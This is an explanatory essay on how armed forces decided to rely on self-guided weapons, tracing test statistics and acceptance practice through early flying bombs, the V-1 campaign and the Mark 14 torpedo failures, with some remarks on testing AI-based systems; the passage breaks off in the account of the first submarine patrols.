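# How militaries decided to trust weapons that guide themselves, from early torpedoes and missiles to AI

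## What autonomous guidance is and how a military accepts a weapon

Autonomous guidance means that a weapon's own mechanism or software, rather than a person, steers it after launch. Torpedoes had a simple form of it by the 1890s, when engineers began fitting them with gyroscopes that held them on course. Pilotless flying bombs followed from 1917, then torpedoes that steered toward the sound of a ship, ballistic missiles, air-to-air missiles, air defence batteries that can fire by themselves and, in the 2020s, aircraft controlled by neural networks.

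Whoever launches a self-guided weapon gives up some control over it and usually can't regain it. An armed force therefore has to decide in advance how far to rely on the weapon, usually with little evidence, because test firings are expensive and tend to destroy the weapon. It can err by sending crews into battle with a weapon that doesn't work or by leaving a good one in the depot. The question it faces depends on the kind of guidance, because each kind replaces a different human decision.

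### What each kind of guidance takes over

Wire-guided anti-tank missiles correct their course largely automatically, but they fall outside the definition of autonomous guidance because a person has to keep aiming at the target until impact. *Guidance and Control*, a naval engineering text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how they work. The gunner keeps an optical sight on the target, a sensor measures how far the missile has strayed from that line of sight, and corrections travel to the missile through a wire trailing behind it.

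Preset guidance removes that person at launch. Before firing, the crew works out the target's position and the path to it and locks both into the weapon. A gyroscope then holds the course. Its fast-spinning wheel keeps its axis pointing the same way while the weapon's body turns around it, and a linkage converts the angle between axis and body into a movement of the rudder. The machine only steers, since people have already chosen the target, the aim and the moment of launch. *Self-Contained Guidance Systems* points out that jamming has no effect on the weapon because it neither sends nor receives signals. The drawback, in the words of FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering*, is "no flexibility after launch". If the wind pushes a flying bomb sideways while its nose stays on the right heading, a simple preset system cannot detect the drift.

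Inertial guidance takes over navigation as well as steering, though people still supply the target's coordinates. An accelerometer, in its simplest form a weight between two springs, measures how quickly the vehicle is speeding up or slowing down. The system adds up acceleration over time to get speed, and speed over time to get distance. FAS describes the usual arrangement as three accelerometers, one each for range, height and direction, on a platform that gyroscopes keep level. The system compares the computed distances with those the crew entered and corrects any difference. A constant error $b$ in measured acceleration grows into a position error of about $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, so a bias of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the weapon 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten.

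Neither method is much use against a moving target. A homing weapon detects the target with its own sensor and steers toward it. An active seeker transmits radar or sound and follows the echo, but a small weapon has room only for a weak transmitter, so its range is short. A semi-active seeker follows the reflection of a radar beam from the launching ship, aircraft or battery, which is more powerful but requires the launcher to keep the beam on the target. A passive seeker detects something the target emits, such as engine heat or propeller noise. FAS rates homing the most accurate guidance against moving targets, but notes that passive homing needs "a certain amount of cooperation from the enemy" and that decoys can fool it. With homing, the final decision about which object to hit passes from the crew to the weapon. The crew picks a ship or an aircraft, but the seeker follows whatever best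 matches the signal it responds to, even if that is a friendly vessel.

A ground-based air defence system can also automate the decision to fire. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer sorts them by speed, height, direction and whether they reply correctly to an electronic identification signal. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets the stored criteria for a threat. The crew watches and may have a few seconds to call off an engagement. This is close to the US Defense Department's official definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A preset flying bomb would not meet that definition.

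Learned software differs mainly in where its behaviour comes from. Engineers train a neural network on many examples, or run it through repeated practice in simulation, and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. Such software can take over any of the decisions above, from recognising a target to flying a dogfight. With a gyroscope, an engineer could name the part that would respond to a given disturbance, but that isn't possible with a neural network. The National Academies' report on testing AI for the US Air Force, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), treats it as certain that a fielded model will meet conditions missing from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Its simplest example is a network that mislabels an object because it has never seen one like it, an error that is much more serious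 in a targeting system than in a photo library.

### From specification to combat report

A new weapon normally passes through a series of checks before a force relies on it. It matters who runs each check, because some of those people have a career or a contract that depends on the result. The present American system is the best documented, so it is a useful reference point, although many weapons of the last century went through much looser checks.

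Acceptance begins with a specification. The service says what it needs, and a programme office turns that into figures for range, accuracy and reliability. The same office is responsible for delivering the weapon and also drafts the master test plan, which the National Academies describe as containing the performance thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, requires the service to approve the plan and, for programmes under central oversight, senior Pentagon test officials to approve it too.

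Developmental testing comes next. Contractors and government engineers run it during design to find faults and measure performance against the contract. Acceptance testing is narrower and checks, before delivery or adoption, that the weapon meets its written specification. The buyer's inspectors usually carry it out. Firing a munition uses it up, so they fire only a sample from each batch. Walter Shewhart, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out the statistics for this kind of sampling in the early 1930s, but industry made little use of these methods until the Second World War, according to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994). A weapon can also pass an acceptance test and still be useless if the specification left out something that matters in battle.

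The Defense Department's standing instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines operational testing as testing of production-standard weapons "under realistic combat conditions and using typical military users". The agency that runs the tests reports directly to the head of the service, not through the programme office. The contractor's staff may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment, which stops the company's best engineers from giving the weapon help it wouldn't get in the field. A weapon that fails goes back to developmental testing.

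A Pentagon office above the service agencies, independent by law, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports on the results. Its position has weakened recently. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, records a November 2025 memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense ordered less test oversight so that weapons would reach the troops faster. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had left the office with more work than it could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

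American rules also call for live-fire tests, which include firing a complete weapon with a real warhead at a realistic target. This test is tempting to skip when the weapon is expensive, and the law allows it in some cases. Under the DoD instruction, the Secretary of Defense can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The programme must then make its case from component tests, validated computer models and, where appropriate, combat data. Replacing the full test this way depends on calculations about chains of components, and on assumptions that are easy to forget.

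Once a weapon enters service, the commands that use it write its doctrine, the official teaching on when and how to use it, and commanders add rules of engagement stating when and against whom they permit force. Crews then write combat reports, which are the only evidence from the conditions the weapon was built for. These reports are hard to interpret because a miss may be the result of bad aim, and the organisation that designed the weapon has an incentive to blame the crew. In the American system, a modification, a drop in performance, a new environment or a new threat can trigger follow-on operational tests, and the DoD instruction calls for adjusting these tests more often where the software keeps changing.

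### Trust and reliability

None of these steps produces trust directly. Reliability is how often a weapon works, which people can in principle measure. For missiles, the usual measure is kill probability, the share of weapons fired that destroy their target under stated conditions. Trust is the willingness of people and institutions to rely on the weapon, and it can rise or fall while reliability stays the same.

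Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that talk of "building trust in" to a system confuses several ideas. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job and avoids doing harm it shouldn't, and that the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. It is assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified circumstances. An operator's trust is a personal readiness to depend on the machine, and it changes with experience. A commander deciding whether to field a missile wants assurance, while the pilot carrying it wants to know when it is worth firing.

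Tate gives an example of trust changing for reasons that have little to do with evidence. When American Airlines put the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may well have reassured passengers, though regulators could learn nothing about the aircraft from it.

Air Force units accept a new aircraft "from a position of explicit trust", in the words of the National Academies, because for seventy years the test community has mostly been right and has fixed what broke. Relying on that record is sensible as long as the testers' methods suit the weapon, but the National Academies committee doubts that they suit AI yet. It prefers to speak of justified confidence, which users build up gradually and for particular tasks. The committee suggests that good performance in low-risk tasks will give users more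 confidence in high-risk ones. It probably will, but it is weaker evidence that the system will perform well there, since high-risk tasks may use parts of the system that the low-risk ones did not.

### How much a handful of tests can show

Suppose each shot fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of $n$ shots without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%; any higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. A hundred shots without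 a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and ten with a rate of up to about 30% by the shortcut, or 26% by the exact formula.

Turned around, the same equation gives the number of consecutive successes that a test needs:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\text{confidence})}{\ln(\text{reliability})}$$

The success-run formula in *Reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021) requires 14 successes in 14 trials to show 80% reliability with 95% confidence, and 59 in 59 to show 95% reliability at the same confidence. If one of those 59 trials fails, testers need 93 trials in total, with no second failure, to show the same reliability. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 trials without a failure, according to the documentation of the reliability software package. A factory can test that many switches, but no navy will fire that many torpedoes to test them.

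Very small samples give less precise estimates of reliability than most people expect. One success in two shots gives an estimate of 50%, but the standard exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Even if both shots succeed, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the weapon works more than about 22% of the time.

With so few complete firings available, engineers test the parts and multiply. If a weapon works only when every component works, and the components fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. Høyland and Rausand credit the rule to Robert Lusser and his work on the German V-1 flying bomb. Take a missile that launches properly 80% of the time, guides properly 80% of the time, and has a fuze (the device that sets off the warhead) that also works 80% of the time. Then

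$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.512$$

and about half the missiles succeed, though no single part looks terrible. Fire a hundred of them and 80 will launch, 64 will reach the target and 51 will explode. The fuze gets only 64 trials out of the hundred, so a fault at the end of the chain is the slowest to show itself, and bad guidance can hide a bad fuze for a long time.

The multiplication assumes that the three failures are independent. Only 40% of the missiles would succeed if the failures never fell on the same shot, and 80% would if they always fell together. In backup systems, by contrast, failures that occur together make the whole less reliable. Two neural networks that each fail once in a thousand cases would, if independent, both fail once in a million. But networks can fail together from a common cause, and the National Academies report, drawing on a presentation by the chipmaker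 Nvidia, warns that testing cannot capture such failures and that the two rates then cannot be multiplied. Nvidia proposed instead pairing a network with conventional rule-based software and having a third module choose between them, on the theory that two such different systems are less likely to be wrong about the same case.

All of these formulas also assume that the test shots resemble the shots fired in war, and in practice this assumption matters most. A weapon might work 98% of the time in calm, clear weather and 40% of the time in rough weather. If the range operates only on calm days, fifty-nine successes in fifty-nine trials would not be very surprising. But if half the combat shots take place in rough weather, the weapon works 69% of the time, and more firings on calm days would just have increased confidence in the wrong number. The 95% confidence figure accounts for chance variation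 within the test conditions, but not for a warhead that differs from the practice version, a crew less skilled than the test crew, or an enemy who has found out what the seeker responds to.

A change to the weapon itself raises the same difficulty. Fifty-nine successes with last year's guidance software are evidence about this year's only if the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. Engineers check this with a regression test, which repeats the earlier trials on the new version. An engineer could often judge by inspection whether a modification to a gyroscope mattered, but retraining a neural network can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

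## Pilotless flying bombs, 1917 to 1945

In April 1915 Peter Cooper Hewitt, the inventor of the mercury vapour lamp, took the idea of a "flying bomb" to Elmer Sperry, whose company made gyroscopes. They wanted a pilotless aeroplane that would carry explosives to a distant target. The ground crew would set its heading, height and flight distance before launch.

Gyroscopes kept the aeroplane level and on its heading, and a barometer controlled its height, since air pressure falls as an aircraft climbs. A small propeller in the airstream turned a counter to measure distance. After a preset number of turns, the mechanism forced the aeroplane into a dive.

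The US Army's version, the Kettering Bug, was smaller and cheaper. Charles Kettering, the inventor of the car self-starter, led the work in Dayton, Ohio. Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, describes the Bug as a biplane covered in muslin and brown wrapping paper, with pneumatic controls by a man from a player-piano company and a distance counter like those in cash registers. When the counter reached a preset number, the mechanism cut the ignition and folded the wings.

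Both counters measured distance through the air, which is not the same as distance over the ground. If the crew sets a distance $d$, the bomb flies at airspeed $v$ and it meets an unforecast headwind $w$, it covers only

$$d\left(1-\frac{w}{v}\right)$$

over the ground. The Navy's specification called for 90 mph and a range of 50 miles. At those figures a 15 mph headwind that nobody had forecast would leave the bomb about 8 miles short, and a crosswind of the same strength would push it 8 miles to one side. Even a perfect autopilot would have had this problem, and the early ones were a long way from perfect.

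### The American trials

Lieutenant T. W. Wilkinson observed a test for the US Navy in September 1916, with Sperry's son Lawrence at the controls of a seaplane. Under automatic control, the plane climbed to the set height, held its course, flew the set distance and dived, and Lawrence had to intervene to stop it crashing. Wilkinson still doubted the weapon's military value, writing that it would strike "at random within the limits of the city or fortress".

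The project received funding once the United States entered the war in April 1917. From September, Navy pilots made more than 100 flights in Curtiss N-9 seaplanes. They took off by hand, let the automatic controls fly the course, and then flew home themselves. The results were good, but the flights did not test the launch, and the seaplanes had a different airframe from the purpose-built flying bomb that followed.

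The first five attempts to launch that aircraft, between November 1917 and January 1918, all failed. Lawrence Sperry then fitted one with skis and flew it himself off the ice of a Long Island bay. Further piloted tests showed that controls good enough for the N-9 could not manage the more responsive new machine, and the testers lengthened its fuselage by two feet. On 6 March 1918 a flying bomb covered 1,000 yards as planned, the only success Werrell counts in 12 launches. In October the team launched an N-9 without a pilot, set to fly 14,000 yards, but the distance gear failed and observers last saw the aircraft heading out over the ocean. To prevent a repeat, the officer in charge allowed the next flying bomb only two gallons of fuel. The catapult threw the fuel to the back of the tank, the engine stalled and the last of the Curtiss bombs crashed.

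The Army first had a four-member board review the flying bomb. Three members reported against it. The fourth, Kettering, reported in favour and then received the contract to develop it.

At Dayton in the autumn of 1918, the Bug succeeded in two of six launches, though that count looks generous. One of the two seems to be the flight of 4 October, when it flew in wide circles for 45 minutes and crashed more than 20 miles away. The other covered 500 yards. On 5 October the Army's Chief Signal Officer, Major General George Squier, wrote to the Chief of Staff comparing the weapon with the invention of gunpowder. The officer in charge ordered 75 more and imagined building as many as 100,000, at $400 to $500 each.

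The war ended before any of this could happen, but the trials went on. One of four launches succeeded at Amityville, New York, and four of 14 at Carlstrom Field, Florida, in 1919. Five of the Florida Bugs crashed during or immediately after launch, and the best flew 16 miles before its engine gave trouble. In his report, the officer who ran these trials asked for a catapult, better engines and larger gyroscopes, but he did not address the ten failures.

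The two programmes together had eight successes in 36 launches, or 22%. The design kept changing, so this isn't the success rate of any single weapon. Engineers could seldom tell from the wreckage what had gone wrong, so they learned little from most of the failures.

Neither service had a weapon it could adopt. Rear Admiral Ralph Earle, the Navy's chief of ordnance, predicted in November 1918 that by the following spring a flying bomb could probably carry 1,000 pounds for 75 miles and land within about a mile and a half of its target. He thought it would be valuable for bombarding cities but of little use against ships or isolated forts. The Navy's only successful flight so far had covered 1,000 yards. After more failures in 1920 and 1921, and with its budget shrinking, the Navy cancelled the work in 1922.

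The Army spent about $275,000 on the Bug and then paid Lawrence Sperry to try again. His 1921 contract offered $5,000 for a single hit in 12 attempts at 30 miles, with more money for further hits and longer ranges. Sperry got his hits in 1922 by having a second aircraft fly within about a mile and a half of the simulated bomb and steer it by radio. The Army's chief engineer objected that a bomb that needed an escort was of little use, but the contract didn't prohibit escort aircraft, and the Army paid Sperry $20,000.

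### The V-1 and its trials

Germany also rejected the flying bomb at first. Shortly before the Second World War, its Air Ministry asked the engine firm Argus for a missile with a range of about 350 miles. *The Flying Bomb*, two chapters in Basil Collier's official history of British home defence (1957), says the ministry shelved the project because the planned targets were purely military and the missile could hardly have been accurate enough to hit them, because radio control equipment was scarce, and because Germany seemed to be winning quickly anyway.

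In early 1942 British bombers attacked Lübeck, and Hitler ordered "terror attacks" on British cities in return. The ministry revived the project. By then German forces held northern France, so the bomb needed much less range and could do without radio control. A cheap pulsejet that lasted little more than half an hour would be enough. In June Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, gave the missile the highest priority. According to Argus's technical director, Milch made the decision based on a verbal description and a rough drawing.

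The V-1's autopilot resembled Sperry's. A gyroscope system driven by compressed air held the course set by a magnetic compass, and a barometric device regulated the height. Signals from both moved the rudder and elevators. A small propeller on the bomb measured the distance flown. After about 38 miles it armed the warhead, and at a preset distance it fired two detonators that locked the rudder and elevators and pushed out spoilers on the tail. This tipped the bomb into a dive, which usually starved the engine of fuel, so people below heard the noise stop a few seconds before the explosion.

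The V-1's higher speed reduced the error caused by wind. At 360 mph, the 15 mph headwind from the earlier example produces an error of about 2 miles over a 50-mile flight, instead of 8. Over 150 miles, roughly the V-1's normal range, the error is still about 6 miles.

The V-1 made its first powered flight on Christmas Eve 1942, covering 1,000 yards from Peenemünde on the Baltic. In May 1943 some of Germany's top leaders visited Peenemünde and decided to put the weapon into full production, the same day it failed in a flying demonstration. In July a V-1 flew 152 miles and landed half a mile from its target, an excellent result but from only one flight. The factory at Fallersleben began production in late September while engineers were still changing the design. British intelligence estimated the failure rate at Peenemünde at between 16% and 33%.

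The German air force kept testing the V-1 after the attack on London had begun. It counted a bomb fired over 225 kilometres as a success if it landed within 30 kilometres of the aiming point; at shorter range, the limit was 15 kilometres. Of the 258 bombs tested between August and November 1944, only 31.4% succeeded.

A trial of the V-1 against fighters was more misleading. Two accounts cited by Werrell place it in northern Italy, probably in 1943, and say it used 20 fighters, including a captured Spitfire. The Germans concluded that they would lose about 10% of their bombs to the defences. British guns, fighters and balloons eventually destroyed 53% of the bombs the British observed.

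### From the first salvo to the last

The launching regiment under Colonel Max Wachtel had trained at Zempin, on the Baltic, with technical experts always at hand. In France it had few dummy missiles to check its hastily built ramps. On the evening of 12 June 1944, about 54 of its 64 sites had launching gear, but two-thirds of them had never fired a trial shot, and essential safety equipment had not arrived. Wachtel had privately thought the date was a mistake but agreed to it under pressure from the corps staff.

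Wachtel's crews were supposed to launch about 500 bombs overnight, but *The Flying Bomb* records ten launches. Five bombs crashed almost at once, one disappeared and four reached England, where one killed six people at Bethnal Green in London. Werrell also reports an earlier salvo of nine, none of which reached Britain. Wachtel's superiors threatened to court-martial him, then relented and gave him three days to fix the problems. Between the night of 15 June and noon the next day, his crews launched 244 bombs at London, 45 of which crashed soon after leaving the ramps.

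Collier's statistical appendix, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, gives the totals for the whole campaign against Britain. The Germans aimed about 200 of the bombs at cities other than London, mostly Southampton and Portsmouth.

| Period | Launched | Observed by defences | Destroyed by defences | Reached London region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 4,361 | 2,934 | 1,241 | 1,270 |
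| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 4,656 | 3,791 | 2,222 | 1,070 |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 1,200 | 638 | 403 | 66 |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 275 | 125 | 91 | 13 |
| Total | 10,492 | 7,488 | 3,957 | 2,419 |

About 2,000 bombs crashed shortly after take-off. As a chain of stages, 71% of those launched came under British observation, 47% of those got past the defences, and 69% of the survivors reached the London region:

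$$0.71 \times 0.47 \times 0.69 \approx 0.23$$

So the regiment, and the bombers that carried some of the later missiles, had to launch more than four for each one that arrived.

The middle figure depended on British defences. A V-1 flew straight and level on a predictable path, so the British could keep using any method of attack that worked. In mid-July they moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where radar had a clearer view and the guns no longer got in the fighters' way. Together with better radar and fuzes that detonated near the target, the move raised the share of observed bombs destroyed from 42% to 59%.

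The Germans had little idea where their bombs were landing. They aimed at Tower Bridge, but on average the bombs fell about four miles to the south-south-east. British intelligence controlled the German agents in London and used them to report that the bombs were overshooting, so that the launch crews would shorten the range. German plots based on these reports put the average point of impact on target. Without aerial photographs, the Germans had no good way to check.

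### Why Germany accepted what others refused

Unlike most of the American flying bombs, most V-1s flew a long way. That difference largely explains the US decisions, but not the British decision to stop development. In 1925 the Royal Air Force began work on the Larynx, a pilotless bomb with a top speed of about 200 mph. One flew 112 miles in 1927 and came down five miles off target. Two more in 1928 flew about 50 miles each and missed by 1.6 and 4.5 miles. Trials in Iraq in 1929 went badly, and in 1936 the Air Staff decided against further development, chiefly because of the cost and the poor accuracy. The Air Staff expected an error of about 10 miles on a 200-mile flight, or 5% of the range. The V-1 had a similar spread for its range, with half falling within seven and a half miles of their average point of impact on a 150-mile flight, which is also 5%.

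What made such an error acceptable to Germany was mainly the size of the target. If the bombs scatter evenly in all directions around the aiming point, following a normal distribution, and half land within a distance $c$, the chance of landing within a distance $R$ is

$$1-2^{-(R/c)^2}$$

With $c$ at 7.5 miles, a bomb has about a 94% chance of landing within 15 miles of the aiming point, a circle roughly the size of Greater London. Its chance of landing within a quarter of a mile, close enough to hit a large factory, is about 1 in 1,300. These figures exclude launch failures and the effect of the defences, and they assume that the aim was centred correctly, which it wasn't. They still show how a weapon far too inaccurate to use against a factory could be usable against a capital.

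Germany's change of mind is the best evidence for this explanation. The same ministry rejected a flying bomb when it wanted to hit military targets and adopted one when it wanted to hit cities. The comparison isn't clean, because by then the range had shortened and a cheaper engine had become practical. A city target also wasn't enough by itself to get a flying bomb adopted. Earle had recommended using his against cities in 1918, and the RAF had concluded by 1929 that beyond 100 miles the Larynx would be limited to large areas.

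Low cost only partly explains why some flying bombs were adopted, because the rejected ones were supposed to be cheap too. The Army estimated that the Bug would cost $500 at most, and the RAF thought it could buy a 300 mph missile for £500 if it ordered 5,000. Estimates of the labour in a V-1 range from 280 man-hours to 3,500 for the ten-thousandth bomb. Low cost did matter once the Germans had to launch four V-1s for each one that arrived. A wartime British study estimated that the Allies spent or lost 3.8 times what the campaign cost Germany, with nearly half of the Allied total going on bombing V-1 targets. Werrell thinks the ratio was closer to 3 to 1 once the fighting on the continent is included, and points out that the Allies, unlike Germany, could afford their share.

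Wartime pressure explains the timing better. In 1918 it led America to sign contracts and place large orders on very thin evidence, but the armistice ended the pressure before anyone had to send the Bug into battle. Britain was at peace in 1936. By 1942 the German air force was short of aircraft and crews and wanted a weapon to match the army's V-2 rocket, and Hitler wanted retaliation, so German leaders had strong reasons to choose a target that the weapon could hit.

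Choosing a city as the target made the weapon usable without making it more accurate. V-1s killed 6,184 civilians in Britain and seriously injured 17,981. On Sunday 18 June 1944 a single bomb killed 121 people at a service in the Guards' Chapel, near Buckingham Palace. A commander who targets a city can count such deaths as results and call the weapon effective without asking whom it hit. If the target were military, missing it and killing bystanders would be a failure, which would give the weapon's owners a reason to improve it or stop using it.

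British statisticians calculated that moving the bombs' average point of impact six miles to the south-east would reduce casualties by 12,000 a month, but it would also mean steering bombs towards particular people. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, argued against this and persuaded the cabinet, though not Churchill.

American commanders also followed the reasoning that had led Germany to bomb London. In 1944 they packed worn-out bombers with explosives and steered them by radio at German military targets, without success. That October, headquarters ordered crews to use the remaining bombers against cities. General Carl Spaatz, the senior American airman in Europe, halted the project in January 1945, mostly because it didn't work.

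### The American copy

In July 1944 the US Army Air Forces received 2,500 pounds of salvaged V-1 parts, and within three weeks they had built a copy, the JB-2. They ordered 1,000 before the end of the month. The first launch, on 12 October, failed, and by 3 December only two of ten launches had succeeded. Even so, they ordered another 1,000 that month. On 14 January 1945 their commander, General Henry Arnold, who as a young officer had watched the Kettering Bug crash near Dayton, ordered 75,000 more.

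Launches became more reliable as the attempts continued. By June 1945, 128 of 164 had succeeded, including about 82% of those since early December. But the bombs were still inaccurate. With preset controls like the German ones, they missed by an average of more than 8 miles at a range of 127 miles. Engineers then added a radar beacon and radio control, and one observer predicted errors of 500 yards at 50 miles. The average error was about 6 miles in 14 tests at 80 miles, and nearly 12 miles in 20 tests at 127 miles, which was worse than without radio control.

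A War Department message in December 1944 called the JB-2 a "terror weapon" that might become valuable if its accuracy improved. Spaatz saw some use for it in harassing the Germans when bad weather grounded his bombers, but only if it did not reduce his supply of ordinary bombs. Planners estimated that the full programme would cost $1.5 billion, take up a quarter of the Allied shipping for Europe and cut bomb production by 17%. In late January 1945 the War Department decided against mass production, although the airmen kept a smaller programme going. Industry had delivered about 1,385 by September 1945, and none was used in combat.

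The United States could refuse the JB-2 because it had plenty of bombers and was winning. Its airmen also believed in precision bombing, at least in principle, and an 8-mile error failed that standard. In postwar tests, the average error fell to 5 miles at a range of 150 miles with preset guidance, and to a quarter of a mile at 100 miles with radar and radio control from the ground.

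## Magnetic torpedoes in three navies, 1926 to 1943

Navies already relied on torpedoes when the first flying bombs were crashing on Long Island, so the torpedo failures of the Second World War occurred in a familiar weapon with some redesigned parts. Between the wars, the United States, Germany and Britain each developed a new exploder, the device that sets off the warhead (called a pistol in Britain and Germany). The new exploders sensed a steel ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the hull, so the torpedo didn't need to hit the ship. They proved unreliable in all three navies. American and German torpedoes also ran too deep, and their contact exploders sometimes failed on a direct hit.

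The main American submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, used preset guidance and could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots. It was bad at keeping the depth the crew had set and at detonating its warhead at the right moment.

### Depth, magnetism and impact

Pressure in still water rises in proportion to depth, so a torpedo can keep its depth by balancing the pressure of the sea against a spring. If the pressure is too low for the depth the crew has set, the mechanism moves the horizontal rudders and the torpedo goes down. But a fast torpedo disturbs the water around it. Frederick Milford, in an article for the Naval Submarine League, explains that the pressure on its skin is far above the still-water value at the nose and can be well below it on the tapering tail, where the Mark 14's designers put the opening for the depth gear. The gear therefore responded to an apparent depth of

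$$h + C\,\frac{v^2}{2g}$$

where $h$ is the true depth, $v$ the speed, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $C$ a number that depends on the position of the opening, positive at the nose and negative on the tail. The gear steers until the apparent depth equals the set depth $d$, so the torpedo levels off at

$$h = d - C\,\frac{v^2}{2g}$$

At 46 knots, $v^2/2g$ is about 94 feet, so a $C$ of only −0.1 would put the torpedo 9 feet too deep. At the Mark 14's slow setting of 31.5 knots, the error would be about 4 feet. Weight in the nose increased the error, and the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for torpedoes, increased the warhead's explosive in steps from 507 pounds to 668.

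Warships had armour and bulges to protect their sides from torpedoes but little protection underneath, where one explosion could break the keel. The magnetic part of the new American exploder, the Mark 6, was meant to set off the torpedo there. It used a coil of wire around a metal rod. As the torpedo approached a ship, the ship's distortion of the earth's magnetic field produced a small voltage in the coil. Vacuum tubes amplified the voltage and released a spring-driven firing pin.

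The exploder's weakness was that its performance depended on where it was used. Milford points out that the coil responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. At Newport, Rhode Island, where the Navy developed the exploder, the earth's field dips steeply, so those changes are fastest almost directly below a ship's keel. Near the equator the field is nearly level, and an exploder that works well at Newport may not work at all.

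The Mark 6 also had to fire on impact. The blow displaced a ring and released a spring, which drove a firing pin upward into a percussion cap. Because the pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, the impact pressed it against its guides as it rose. For a given stopping distance, this force grows with the square of the torpedo's speed. An earlier exploder with the same impact mechanism had worked well at 33.5 knots. At 46.3 knots the force was $(46.3/33.5)^2 \approx 1.9$ times as great, enough to bend the guides, and the pin could then miss the cap or strike it too weakly.

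### The evidence before the war

Engineers at the Newport Torpedo Station began work on the exploder in June 1922. In May 1926 they fired two torpedoes with live warheads at L-8, an obsolete submarine. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first passed under the target without exploding and the second broke it in two. The test proved that the exploder could work but gave almost no idea how often it would, since the confidence interval for its success rate ran from about 1% to 99%. ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official war history, omits the failed shot and credits the sinking to the first shot.

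The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* compares this result with the 50% success rate that the Bureau later required of a radio proximity fuze before production. This comparison makes the torpedo look better than it should, because an anti-aircraft gun can fire hundreds of shells in an action, while a submarine carries about two dozen torpedoes and may reveal itself when it fires one.

Nobody fired another live torpedo with the magnetic exploder at a target before the war. The Navy did hold one large trial with the cruiser *Indianapolis*, which included about 100 instrumented shots between 10° north and 10° south and produced some 7,000 readings. An electric eye in the practice head photographed the hull overhead, and the exploder set off a little gun cotton if it reacted. *The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes* (Vose, 2004) is therefore wrong to repeat the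 complaint that the Navy never tested the exploder near the equator.

Still, the 100 shots left several conditions untested. The torpedoes ran under the ship, as the designers intended, so the trial couldn't show how the exploder would behave on a torpedo set to strike the hull. It also didn't set off a real warhead or reproduce months of storage and handling in a submarine. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes the camera in the pre-war tests as a substitute for the magnetic sensor. If that is right, some of those tests showed only that the torpedo had passed under the ship.

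Admiral William Pratt, then the Navy's senior officer, offered the Bureau the hulk of the destroyer *Ericsson* for another test. But he wouldn't allow a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if she sank, although she was due for scrapping. The Bureau declined. In 1939 Newport reported that exploders were firing early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers weren't testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections but no live shots.

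The evidence on depth looked much better, and it was wrong. Newport fired each torpedo from a barge with a practice head full of water, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. A recorder in the head registered the pressure of the sea. Vose, whose father was Newport's production officer, remembers these recorders as very accurate, and in a tank of still water they were. On a moving torpedo, however, the recorder sat just behind the nose, where the pressure happened to be too low by nearly the same amount as at the opening on the tail. With the same $C$ as the depth gear, its reading is

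$$h + C\,\frac{v^2}{2g} = d$$

which is the set depth, however deep the torpedo really ran. The two instruments agreed because they shared an error.

Newport sometimes fired through nets as well. But nets drift and sag in a current, so when the holes didn't match the recorder's reading, the staff trusted the recorder. Fleet exercises didn't show how deep torpedoes ran, because crews set them to pass under the target and nobody measured how far under. In a 1938 destroyer exercise off Coronado, California, half the torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their noses after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water. The Bureau sent an officer, who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

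### What the submarines found

Tyrell Jacobs, captain of the submarine *Sargo*, fired 13 torpedoes on his first war patrol, in December 1941, and hit nothing. He had his crew disconnect the magnetic part of the exploder and got into considerable trouble for it.

Newport's tests in October 1941 had indicated that the Mark 14 ran 4 feet too deep, but the submarine commands did not hear of this until the following spring, after more tests had given the same figure. Newport attributed the error to practice heads that were lighter than warheads. These were one cause, but Newport's explanation left out another, the misplaced pressure opening.

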